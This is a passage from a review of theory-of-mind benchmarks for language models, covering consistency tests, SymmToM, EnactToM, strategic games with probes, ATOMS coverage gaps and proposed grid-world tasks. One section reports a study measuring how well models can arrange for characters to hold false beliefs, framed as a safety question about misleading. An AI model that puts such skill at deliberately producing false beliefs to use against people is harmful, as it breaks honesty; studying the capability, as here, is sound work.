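To test abstractness, the researchers correlated the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each possible answer in one setting with those it gave for the matching questions in the other. If GPT-4o applied a single abstract theory in both settings, the correlations should be close to 1.

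| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

Beliefs carried over fairly well, but desires hardly did. In MMToM-QA, models working from the text similarly did much better on beliefs than on goals. Both results are reasons not to treat a high false-belief score as a measure of theory of mind in general.

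The correlation for actions is harder to interpret. When the right prediction is "box" most of the time, the correlation depends heavily on a few unusual cases and on small differences in confidence. The two settings also may not be quite equivalent, since an 85-minute wait may put a person off more or less than a 50-step walk. It would help to know how closely people's answers agree across the two settings.

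The consistency test avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. If a model's predictions and explanations come from the same theory, its explanations should match the result of applying inverse planning to its own predictions.

Suppose Jason likes only apples and thinks there are some in the basket. A model predicts that he will open the basket with a probability of 0.9 if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds only apples or both fruits. If the three beliefs are equally likely before he acts and he opens the basket, the probability that he thinks the box holds only oranges is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%. If the model instead answers that he thinks the box is full of apples, that answer is inconsistent with its own predictions, which give him only a 0.1 probability of opening the basket with that belief.

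GPT-4o's inferences did not match its predictions in this way. Muchovej and colleagues then tried a more lenient check, in which they gave the model back the beliefs and desires it had inferred and tested whether it now predicted the action it had been explaining. Many inferences would pass this check, including odd ones no person would make, but GPT-4o still fell short of a perfect score in both settings.

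Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024 on one version of GPT-4o, released that May. They expected other models of the time to do similarly but did not test any. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the method needs no new equipment and would suit a grid world well. A designer could ask a model to predict an agent's route from its goal and later, on the same board, to infer the goal from that route. The designer could then repeat both questions with the rooms replaced by shops and the doors by opening hours.

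### Behaviour or computation as the standard

Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "have". In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman distinguish two standards. A model meets the first if it attributes the same mental states to people as a human would. To meet the second, it must also reach its answer through the same kind of computation as a human. They observe that most positive claims about language models rely on the first standard and most negative ones on the second, so both kinds of claim can be true.

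They prefer the second, and give the example of a robot in the mirror test. Psychologists put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show neither that it recognised itself nor that the test is worthless for animals. Quesque and Rossetti raise a related objection to tests for people.

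The robot is easy to expose, however, by putting the dot on somebody else. Similarly, a model that has stored the answers to old test questions will fail on new ones. Behaviour over a wide enough range of cases therefore reveals a good deal about the computation behind it, as long as the cases are free of misleading clues. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. A grid-world task can avoid this clue by using an object such as a red ball, which has no usual place on the board.

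Requiring a model to perform the same computation as people also raises the question of what people compute. Hu, Sosa and Ullman mention several proposals. People may work backwards from actions using a theory of how minds cause behaviour, as in inverse planning. They may imagine what they would do themselves, or go straight from visible cues to a mental state. As long as psychologists disagree about this, there is no agreed account of human reasoning to compare a model with. The requirement that a model's answers be consistent with one another is easier to apply. It allows for a theory of mind quite unlike the human one, and a tester can check it without access to the model's internals.

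A model may fail a harder test for reasons that have nothing to do with minds, because each added agent, door or unfamiliar rule gives it more to remember. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that designers state these extra demands and include control questions that test them separately. They also warn against assuming that people would get everything right. In a 2024 experiment by James Strachan and others, people did worse on altered false-belief stories like Ullman's, although the language models' scores fell further.

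## Tests in which the model must act on what others think

In most of the tests so far, the tested model watches other agents and answers questions about them. A model can answer well and still not use those answers when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. They count reporting beliefs, desires and other mental states as part of literal theory of mind. Psychologists rarely test the two separately because they assume that a person who can predict a partner's behaviour will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of a language model.

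### Predicting a move and responding to it

Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by how much a player loses compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (best possible reward − reward obtained)

T is the number of rounds. Paper wins every round against an opponent that always plays rock, so a player that chooses at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers prompted the model separately for its own move and for its prediction of the opponent's move. They then calculated the regret of a player that always chose the best reply to those predictions.

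| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that counts past moves and rewards | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but played almost at random. Predicting is close to what a language model learns in training, since after fifty rounds of "rock" the most likely next word is "rock". Choosing paper takes a further step, and a model may not use its answer to one prompt when it responds to another. Putting the prediction in the prompt did not solve the problem. Mixtral still had a regret of 0.64 when its prompt included its own predictions, which were right 92% of the time. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt gave the opponent's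 actual next move.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, which reasons in writing before it answers, played very well but often predicted its opponent's moves wrongly. A player can learn from its wins that paper works without ever predicting that its opponent will play rock. But the model's regret rose to 0.91 against opponents that reacted to earlier moves.

These results show that a player's ability to predict what others will do can differ from its ability to act on those predictions. They reveal little about mental states, because a program that only counts moves did well on both measures. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition requires a player to adapt to others but not to represent their minds. Testing theory of mind in the sense of attributing mental states requires a situation in which the right action depends on what someone else knows or believes.

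*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) gives a simple example. A tailor and a surgeon, who can't communicate, win if they choose the same word from "bicycle, scalpel, fabric, stitches". If each knows the other's trade, "stitches" is the natural choice. In another version, the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is, and the tailor knows this. The surgeon will then probably choose "scalpel", so the tailor should too. There are no past moves, so neither player can predict the other's choice by counting them.

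### SymmToM: trading information on a grid

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) describes SymmToM, a grid world in which knowledge matters over many turns. It has three or four agents with identical abilities. Each starts with some of the available pieces of information, and everyone knows who started with what. On each turn, an agent can move one cell and say one piece it knows. All agents can see the whole board, but they hear only what agents in neighbouring cells say. ToM-SSI later used a similar limit on hearing for its questions.

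Agents earn rewards by learning new pieces and by telling others something new. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its own recharge base for a bonus, after which it forgets what it learned from others and starts again. With n agents and c pieces, the bonus is (n − 1)c, while an ordinary turn earns at most n + c − 2. For four agents and twelve pieces, the bonus is 36 and an ordinary turn earns at most 14. Because agents forget, an agent's record of what others know can go out of date.

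To avoid repeating what others already know, an agent has to track three things:

- what it has said, and who was close enough to hear
- what it has heard others say, and who else was close enough to hear
- what other agents may have told one another out of its hearing

The agents have to guess the last of these. One version assumed that nothing was said out of earshot. Another assumed that each speaker chose the piece that the fewest listeners knew. All the agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error over 60,000 episodes, not language models. The table gives the average reward per agent with four agents on a six-by-six board.

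| Player | 4 pieces | 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Network that receives a full list of what everyone knows | 70 | 32 |
| Best network with a built-in record of others' knowledge | 40 | 26 |
| Network with a general-purpose memory | 30 | 16 |
| Network without memory | 34 | 13 |
| Fixed rule: meet in the centre and take turns saying everything | 60 | 74 |

Across all settings, the best network with a built-in record earned 42% more on average than the one with a general-purpose memory. Sclar and colleagues conclude that modelling other agents' knowledge helps, and that the gap to the fully informed network leaves plenty of room for improvement.

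With twelve pieces, however, the fixed-rule agents in the last row of the table earned more than twice as much as the fully informed network, even though they keep no record of what anyone else knows. High reward on this board therefore doesn't require theory of mind if all the agents follow a good routine. The fully informed network's low score also shows that an agent can know exactly what everyone else knows and still plan badly.

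The researchers also built small boards on which they controlled every agent but one. In a test of second-order theory of mind, the tested agent had to anticipate where another agent would go to trade information, and meet it there. The networks passed about 75% of the time on average, but the network without memory passed 74% of the time, about as often as those that tracked others' knowledge. Passing is therefore not good evidence of reasoning about another agent's thoughts. Sclar and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on the other agent's visible movement.

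### EnactToM: private information in a household

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a harder version of the same problem. Usually two or three agents share a simulated 3D house, and each has rooms it cannot enter, a limited number of messages, and private information called secrets. In more than half of the tasks, some agents can't message each other directly. An agent may learn from a secret which cabinet an object belongs in, but never whom to tell.

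In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but can't enter that room. Agent 2 can move the frame but knows neither fact. Each agent can send one message. In the run that Juneja and colleagues describe, agent 0 worked on other chores for fifteen turns. Agent 1 guessed the wrong cabinet and told agent 2, which put the frame there. Agent 0 identified the right cabinet in its message on turn 16, which was too late.

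The goals also include nested knowledge. Juneja and colleagues write K for "knows", so that

K₀(K₁(the bowl is on the table))

means that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. In 109 of the 300 tasks the nesting is three layers deep, while in 112 there is a single layer, which requires only that one agent learn a fact. These knowledge goals do not count towards success. A team solves a task if every object ends up in the right place and condition, and the knowledge goals become questions that the agents answer afterwards.

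An AI agent wrote the tasks, and the researchers tested each one in a control run that gave every agent all the secrets. If the team still failed, they rejected the task, because the difficulty must lie in moving around the house or handling objects. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. When the researchers let secrets include instructions about whom to tell, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, so deciding what to say to whom is evidently a large part of the difficulty.

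Seven models attempted each task in a standard set and a hard set three times. On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three runs, but the models answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

### Weighing the gap between acting and answering

Comparing 0% with 45% exaggerates the gap, because the 0% score requires three successes in a row and the 45% is an average over single attempts. On single attempts, which the table reports, the comparison is about 5% with 45%. If both scores require three successes in a row, it is 0% with about 16%. The zero is expected, since a model with a 5% chance on each run would solve a given task three times in a row only once in 8,000 tries.

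| Model | Standard set: acting | Standard set: answering | Hard set: acting | Hard set: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all seven | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard set, the models acted and answered about equally well on average, and both Gemini models did better at acting. The large gap appears only on the hard set, partly because of how Juneja and colleagues made it. The AI agent that wrote the tasks worked from examples. Tasks that earlier models had failed made up 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. The researchers also say their pipeline normally accepted a task only if the model failed with private information and succeeded with shared information. Some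 tasks will meet that condition by luck. If a model has a 50% chance of success in each case, it will show that pattern a quarter of the time.

The scores for answering are also puzzling because they more than doubled on the supposedly harder set. Its questions may be easier. For example, when agents fail to share information, there may be less to keep track of, and "does not know" may be the right answer more often. Whatever the reason, the size of the gap depends on the questions as well as on how well the models use the information they have.

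The samples are also smaller than the full 300 tasks. The percentages and error margins fit about 40 tasks in each set rather than 150. Three of the seven models had incomplete runs, and the researchers counted missing attempts as failures.

There is still good evidence of a real weakness. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination, such as an agent withholding a crucial fact or asking a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter. In eight cases, an agent did something useful but didn't make sure the right teammate knew. That lapse alone could not have failed the task, because knowledge goals don't count toward success, so something else must also have gone wrong.

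The questions come too late to show whether an agent knew the relevant fact and ignored it. In the picture-frame task, agent 0 needed to realise at the start that its partners lacked the cabinet's name. An agent that realises this only at the end may act badly and still answer correctly. A better test would ask the question when the agent is deciding what to do, in a copy of the run so that the question doesn't give the agent a hint. It would also run every model on the final tasks with all secrets shared, and report how much each model's performance drops when the secrets are private.

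### Arranging what others will believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The standard task has a model read a story and report a character's belief. In their version, the model receives a list of beliefs and must make the characters hold them. It moves characters and objects between rooms so that each character sees some events and misses others. It can't say anything to the characters, who go wherever it sends them. Some goals involve second-order beliefs, and the largest tasks combine three goals.

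Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks. Each person did 15, so the human results cover every task once. The researchers also made a question version of each task, a story in which the same beliefs arise, followed by questions about them. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. People did not take it.

| Who took the test | False beliefs: answering | False beliefs: acting | True beliefs: acting |
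|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| People | – | 55% | 89% |

Three of these models have the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe. GPT-5 does not, and it solved 74 false-belief tasks by acting even though it failed the question version. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple way to produce a belief when it acts, but must follow a sequence of events it didn't choose when it answers a question.

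People and all the models were better at producing true beliefs in a character than false ones. To produce a true belief, the model only has to ensure the character sees the relevant event, whereas a false belief also requires keeping the character from seeing later changes. Slater and colleagues call the difference a positive sign for safety, because it suggests that models are better at informing than at misleading. This is only weakly reassuring for GPT-5, whose scores for true and false beliefs differ by eight percentage points, compared with 34 for people. The study measured whether models can produce false beliefs on request, and the researchers say it gives no evidence about when a model would choose to do so.

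GPT-5's lead over people also needs qualifying. People used a drag-and-drop picture, because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text, and the researchers included only those who passed two practice tasks. People's scores also varied less between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more than people do on associations between words and less on a single general ability.

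The characters are also simpler than people. They never guess at what they have missed, wonder why someone sent them out of the room, or refuse to leave. A model can therefore solve these tasks by keeping a record of who witnessed what and searching for moves that produce the required record. This method uses the link between seeing and believing, but it leaves out the desires and suspicions that affect what people conclude.

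### Broken links in strategic games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside models for the point at which good information fails to become good play. They used three open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and three kinds of game:

- repeated games in which two players each choose A or B
- an extended version of a simple poker game, with hidden cards
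- The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word while one of them, who doesn't know the word, tries to blend in

They trained simple probes to read hidden facts about the game, such as an opponent's strategy, from a model's internal activity just before it acted. They call what the probes found the model's "internal beliefs", in the game-theory sense of a set of probabilities over something hidden. They do not claim that these are beliefs in the psychological sense.

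The first gap was between what a model had observed and what it said. On four of five measures, the probes recovered the hidden fact more accurately than the model stated it when asked. But the model's internal beliefs became less accurate when it had to combine several steps of inference, and they responded less and less to new evidence over a long game.

The second failure was that the models often didn't choose the best action given their beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief that the probe found. Llama's choices covered only 34% of the distance between random and perfect play. One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best.

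The 95% figure is weaker evidence about theory of mind than it looks. In the sample game that Sobotka and colleagues print, B has a higher payoff than A whatever the opponent does, so a player needs no belief about the opponent. They drew the payoffs at random, and if each payoff is independent of the others, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games. A bad choice in those games shows that the model failed to compare four numbers, not that it failed to use a belief. In the other games, the relevant belief is how often the opponent has played A, and a count of past moves gives this almost as well as the probe does.

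In a more informative test, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent and checked whether the models' play changed to match. In the repeated games, play moved in the right direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the beliefs influenced action, but weakly. The researchers could not examine GPT-5.4 mini's internal activity, so they compared its play with its stated beliefs. The gap between them nearly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

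### One score for several mental states

These tests cover fewer mental states than their realistic settings suggest.

| Test | What the model has to work out | Categories involved | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | The opponent's next move | None required | Reward |
| SymmToM | Who heard which piece of information | Percepts, knowledge | Reward |
| EnactToM | What partners know and where they can go; in half of the tasks, also their private aims | Percepts, knowledge, desires, intentions | Every object in the right place and condition |
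| Slater and colleagues' tasks | What characters will believe after seeing some events and missing others | Percepts, beliefs | Every required belief and fact in place |
| Strategic games | An opponent's habits, cards or secret role | Knowledge; in The Chameleon, also deception | Payoff |

The main result of each test is whether the model succeeded or how much it earned. That is the right measure for someone who wants to know whether a team of agents will get a job done, but it gives little information about why they fail. Suppose a task has four steps: noticing who could see an event, inferring what they now believe, choosing a message, and carrying out the plan. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 66% of tasks, and so does a model that gets the first three steps right 99% of the time and the last one 68% of the time. Better theory of mind would hardly help the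 second model, but its total score is the same as the first model's.

A grid world can test mental-state categories separately even when the model has to act. Suppose the tested model controls Green in the Red and Green ball task and has just moved the ball to Room 3. Green can send Red one message about the ball, for a small penalty. On earlier boards, Red has either taken detours to collect balls or ignored them.

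| Does Red want the ball? | Did Red see the move? | Green's best action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tell Red where the ball is |
| Yes | Yes | Stay silent |
| No | No | Stay silent |
| No | Yes | Stay silent |

A model that always stays silent gets three of the four boards right, so a model should earn credit only for getting all four right. A model has ignored what Red knows if it sends the message when Red saw the move, and what Red wants if it sends the message when Red has no interest in balls. In separate runs on the same boards, the designer could ask the model what Red knows and wants, to see whether it misjudged Red or failed to use a correct judgement.

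## Which mental states the test suites leave out

Most test suites cover few mental states other than knowing and wanting. Some omit whole ATOMS categories, and some test only one or two of the abilities in a category. ATOMS itself gives little or no coverage to states such as forgetting, curiosity and obligation.

### Categories that benchmarks neglect

In 2023, Ma and colleagues reviewed 21 benchmarks and marked which ATOMS categories each one covers. By a count of those marks, 11 benchmarks cover intentions, 10 cover beliefs, 5 each cover emotions and percepts, 4 cover desires, and 3 each cover knowledge and non-literal communication. Intentions, the most common category in the benchmarks, appear in only 4% of the studies of young children that ATOMS is based on.

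Part of this imbalance arises because the review focuses on benchmarks that explicitly target theory of mind or hidden mental states. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that language researchers have studied emotion and non-literal speech thoroughly, for example in dialogue systems, but have rarely called this work theory of mind.

Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) added about twenty entries to the 2023 table and found that most work still used false-belief tests, usually versions of the Sally-Anne and misleading-container tasks. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 benchmarks, most of them from 2023 and 2024. All 13 cover beliefs, and five cover only beliefs. The review leaves out purely spatial tests such as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which concerns goals and preferences, so it probably overstates how much the field focuses on belief.

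These tables also depend on how reviewers label the questions. Sarıtaş and colleagues list FANToM, the set of group conversations, as testing both belief and knowledge, while the other review lists only belief. The other review also classifies the goals in MMToM-QA as intentions, although a question about which object someone is looking for could equally be about desire.

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the 13, with 2,860 original multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It covers six categories and 31 of the 39 sub-abilities. It leaves out percepts because those tests need visual cues. It also omits the sub-abilities that mix several others, and the one about seeing intentions in ambiguous moving figures. A grid world could fill some of the gaps in a story-based test, because a board can easily show where someone is looking or how a figure moves.

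Relying on famous tasks also leaves gaps. ToMBench started with eight well-established tasks from psychology, which covered all six of its belief abilities and all six of its non-literal communication abilities, but only one of four for intentions and one of four for knowledge. It needed extra questions for 12 abilities, including hidden emotions and failed actions. Some abilities may have as few as 20 questions, and with so few, chance alone can shift a score by about 20 percentage points either way. ToMBench is therefore better at measuring a model's overall level than its profile across the 31 abilities.

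*CogToM*, which has 8,513 items in 46 tasks, does include percepts. It tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025. Most scores for emotion, desire and non-literal communication were between 80% and 95%. The median for percepts was about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human annotators agreed with one another on every percept item.

That result needs some caution because the models had to answer at once, without reasoning in writing. Also, in one perspective-taking task, the researchers could not get GPT-5.1 to write usable new scenes, so they reused five example scenes with the object names swapped. A model that misreads those few layouts will fail many items. Still, the models did worst in the one category that ToMBench had left out, so leaving a category untested may hide a real weakness.

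Percepts are still hard to classify. *Jev-ToM* (October 2026) counts CogToM's percept items in its totals but leaves them out of its ability groups until its researchers can map them more finely. It also merges goals, desires and intentions into one group. It therefore reports no separate score for percepts or for intentions.

### Abilities missing within a category

2D-ATOMS has at least one task for every mental-state category, but its tasks leave out many of the 39 sub-abilities. Ma and colleagues did not publish a comparison of the tasks with the sub-abilities, so the matches below are a judgement based on their task descriptions. Someone else might place one or two tasks differently.

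| Category and number of sub-abilities | Closest match for each 2D-ATOMS task | Sub-abilities without a task |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions (5) | Next action: predicting actions from intentions. Current subgoal: seeing intentions in moving figures | Completing a failed action; telling apart identical acts with different intentions; explaining intentions |
| Desires (4) | Preference: how desires affect actions | Different people's desires; several desires in one person; acting against a stated desire |
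| Percepts (4) | View range: how sight affects action | What someone sees from another position; harder cases that need mental rotation; hearing |
| Knowledge (4) | Known location: how being told leads to knowing | How seeing leads to knowing; knowledge needed for pretend play; the pull of new things |
| Beliefs (7) | First-order: false belief about a location. Second-order: belief about another's belief | Misleading containers; mistaken identity; linking beliefs to actions or emotions; a broken sequence; mixed tests |
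| Emotions (8) | Lake: typical reactions | Unusual reactions; different people's feelings about one event; mixed feelings; hidden feelings; moral emotions; controlling emotions; mixed tests |
| Non-literal communication (7) | Claimed visit: lies for one's own benefit | Irony; white lies; untruths told by mistake; humour; social gaffes; mixed tests |

The nine tasks cover nine of the 39 sub-abilities, or nine of 36 if we exclude the three that are mixed tests. On a generous reading, we could also count moral emotions, since the lake task involves a reprehensible act.

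Several of the nine matches are loose. The preference and view-range tasks involve inferring a mental state from an action, while the children's tests often involve predicting an action from a mental state. The match for lying is the loosest, because a model can check the claim without considering what the speaker believes.

The test suites leave out some of the tests that psychologists use most, above all the misleading container. Of the 830 studies in the ATOMS review, 143 test mistaken identity, 130 test desires that differ between people, and 107 test hidden emotions. Leaving out an ability that only one study has ever tested, such as recognizing the belief created by a broken sequence, matters much less.

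A model that scores well on one ability in a category may score much worse on another. In *CogToM*, the models averaged about 95% on questions about a person with several desires, but only about 60% on the yummy-yucky task, in which a person's tastes may differ from one's own. A suite that contained only the first task would give a "desire" score that was much too high.

Many of these gaps would be easy to fill in a grid world. An opaque box can hold something unexpected. Two agents can prefer different colours, and the tested model can predict which ball each will take. An agent can repeatedly fail to open a locked door, and the model can identify what the agent was trying to do. ToM-SSI and SymmToM already test hearing. For mistaken identity, a designer could make a white ball look blue from a distance and tell the tested model this rule. An agent that has seen the ball only from across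 the room would then mistake it for a blue one.

Irony, white lies and gaffes need speech, but short messages would be enough, because the board can supply the facts that distinguish these remarks. If Red and Green both see that a corridor is blocked, and each sees the other looking, Red can say "What a lovely clear path" ironically, because it expects Green to know the corridor is blocked. If Green has not seen the corridor, the same words are more likely a lie. For a white lie, earlier boards could show that Red dislikes white balls, and Red could then thank Green warmly for bringing one. For a gaffe, Red could complain about whoever moved the blue ball, without knowing that Green moved it as a favour.

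Hidden and mixed feelings are harder to test because a grid figure has no face. A designer could give each agent a visible mood sign and let the agent show a false one when others are watching. The model would have to compare the sign with what the agent wanted and got. People would have to confirm the answers, as in other emotion tasks.

### A sketch: shutting someone in by accident

ATOMS includes the ability to see that identical acts can come from different intentions. A test of this needs only a Room 2 whose door opens just from the main room. Green walks into Room 2 and stands in a corner that can't be seen from the doorway. Red is in Room 1 at the time, with the door either open, so that it can see Green go in, or shut, so that it can't. Red then comes out, walks to Room 2, shuts the door and leaves. Red makes the same moves after leaving Room 1 in both cases, and Green is always trapped,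 but Red could have intended this only if it saw Green go in.

Earlier boards show Red's habits. Red shuts every door it passes on half of them and leaves doors open on the other half. The model must say whether Red meant to shut Green in, answering "yes", "no" or "the path does not show".

| Did Red see Green go in? | Red's habit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves doors open | Yes |
| Yes | Shuts every door | The path does not show |
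| No | Leaves doors open | No |
| No | Shuts every door | No |

Inverse planning explains the first two rows. Suppose half of the agents that see Green go in want to trap it, and these shut the door 90% of the time. An agent with no such wish shuts it 5% of the time if it normally leaves doors open, and 90% of the time if it normally shuts them. The probability that Red meant to trap Green is then

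0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05) = 95% for an agent that normally leaves doors open

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.90) = 50% for an agent that normally shuts them

A model that judges by the result answers "yes" every time and gets one of the four boards right. A model that only checks whether Red saw Green gets three right, so the test should give credit only for all four. The question should be about what Red intended, not about blame, because some people may blame an agent that knowingly shuts another in out of habit, even if trapping it was not the goal.

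### States that ATOMS leaves out

The ATOMS team excluded joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing together, because it considered this a forerunner of theory of mind. It excluded moral reasoning as a more complex ability that builds on theory of mind. It also excluded empathy, which it defined as coming to feel another person's emotion while knowing that the emotion is the other person's. Excluding empathy suits tests of language models because a model can correctly identify that an agent is sad without feeling anything itself.

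ATOMS is also limited to tests for children under six, and Ma and colleagues warn that it therefore captures early and possibly rudimentary forms of theory of mind. Understanding of sarcasm, gaffes and white lies continues to develop through adolescence. In their 2025 review, Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest drawing on a collection of 127 tests for children up to age 12.

Some newer suites cover more. *CoMMET* (2026), which uses pictures as well as text, covers the seven ATOMS categories and adds moral reasoning. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, a story-based suite with 71 kinds of task that also covers relationships, power and social norms. The best of 20 models scored 72% on SoMBench, lower than the best scores on *CogToM*, partly because the researchers rewrote questions to make them harder and used models to filter them.

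The table lists some states that ATOMS lacks or barely covers, and whether a board could test them.

| State | Place in ATOMS | Could a board test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Two measures, on the pull of new things | Yes, if an agent can miss one event while watching another |
| Forgetting | One measure, on untruths told after forgetting | Yes |
| Degree of confidence | No sub-ability of its own | Yes, as Ying and colleagues did with mazes |
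| Pretence | Three measures | Yes, if the agent also shows that it knows the truth |
| Curiosity | No sub-ability of its own | Yes, from a detour that brings only information |
| Obligation | None | Partly |
| Regret | No sub-ability of its own | Partly: the board can show the lost chance but not the feeling |
| Imagination, pain, mood | None | Hardly at all |
| The tested model's own states | No sub-ability of its own | Partly |

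Most boards leave out attention by treating everything in view as noticed. A designer could let each agent register only one event at a time. If two balls move at once and Red is following the blue one, Red will later look for the white ball in its old place, even though both moved in Red's view. The prompt would have to state this rule, or earlier boards would have to show it.

Pretence can look like false belief. An agent that carries an empty box to a table and "serves" from it may be playing or may think the box is full of balls. When it needs a real ball, it will go to where the balls are if it was pretending, or open the box if it was mistaken. *CogToM* has a similar story that contrasts pretend play with mistaken identity.

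An agent's curiosity shows in how much effort it spends to get information. If Red already has everything it needs and still walks ten steps to look into a closed room, the detour suggests that it wants to know what is inside. A good test would include a matched board on which Red still lacks a ball, where the same detour would be an ordinary search for it.

The reliability of what someone has heard is closely related to confidence. *SocialArena* (2026) keeps the seven ATOMS categories but defines knowledge to include distinguishing knowing from believing, and experience from second-hand information. On a board, Red could see one ball go into a room and hear about another from an agent that has often been wrong. Red should then be more willing to make a long trip for the first ball.

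### A sketch: forgetting

In Sclar and colleagues' procedure for tracking beliefs, an agent's record stays the same until the agent learns something new. Grid-world belief tasks generally work in the same way, so their agents never forget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, propose a more general framework in which the state of the world has three parts, the environment E, memory M and observations O. Memory changes according to its own rule:

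P(memory at the next step | present action, present state)

A designer can use this rule to make an agent forget. Suppose Red forgets where the ball is after 20 steps without seeing it. Earlier boards show the tested model that Red goes straight back to the ball after a short wait, but after a long one searches the rooms, nearest first, until it finds the ball. The search distinguishes forgetting from losing interest, because an agent that had lost interest would not look for the ball.

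On the test boards, Red sees the ball in Room 2, goes into Room 1, shuts the door and waits there for 5 or 30 steps. Meanwhile, Green either leaves the ball alone or moves it to Room 3, the room nearest to Room 1, and then shuts the doors of both rooms. The model must predict which room Red will try first.

| Red's wait | Where the ball is | What Red remembers | Room Red tries first |
|---|---|---|---|
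| 5 steps | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| 5 steps | Room 3 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| 30 steps | Room 2 | Nothing | Room 3 |
| 30 steps | Room 3 | Nothing | Room 3 |

A model that always names the ball's real location gets the first and last boards right. A model that has learned the usual false-belief pattern names the place where Red last saw the ball and gets the first two right. Only a model that accounts for Red's memory gets all four right.

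A model could still take a shortcut by linking long waits with the nearest room. To rule this out, the designer could add boards on which Red waits 30 steps but its door opens briefly near the end, so that Red sees the ball in Room 2 again and goes there. Adding a second agent with a longer memory would also work, because the model would have to keep track of how long each agent's memory lasts.

### What movement cannot reveal

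A path is evidence for a mental state only if agents with that state move differently from agents without it. In terms of odds,

odds of the state after seeing the path = odds before × P(path | state) ÷ P(path | no state)

An agent's behavior can be strong evidence that it has forgotten something. If an agent that has forgotten the ball tries Room 3 first 80% of the time, and an agent that remembers the ball does so by mistake 5% of the time, then seeing an agent try Room 3 first makes the odds that it has forgotten the ball 16 times higher.

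Pain is hard to identify from an agent's movements. If an agent always walks around red tiles, the tiles may hurt it, frighten it or simply reduce its score. All three would produce the same path, so the path is not evidence for one over another. Inverse planning can recover the size of the penalty but not what the penalty feels like. Mood is hard to identify for the same reason, because an agent that dawdles may be gloomy or may just plan carelessly. Imagination may produce no movement at all.

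A designer could write "Red is in pain" in the prompt, but the model would then learn about the pain from the sentence, so the board would add nothing. For states like pain, a story-based test or a video of a person's face is the better choice.

Obligation lies in between. Suppose Red promises to bring Green a key, then sees a ball it likes and goes after that instead. On a matched board, Red goes after the ball without having promised anything. The paths are identical, but Green has reason to complain only on the first board. The model can find that difference in the record of messages, so the task mainly tests whether it knows what a promise is. The designer could also test mental states by varying whether Green heard the promise. If Green did not hear it, Green will not expect the key, though Red may still feel bound to bring it. If Red gives up the ball to keep the promise, its path can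 count as evidence that it feels bound, but Red may also be hoping for a favour in return.

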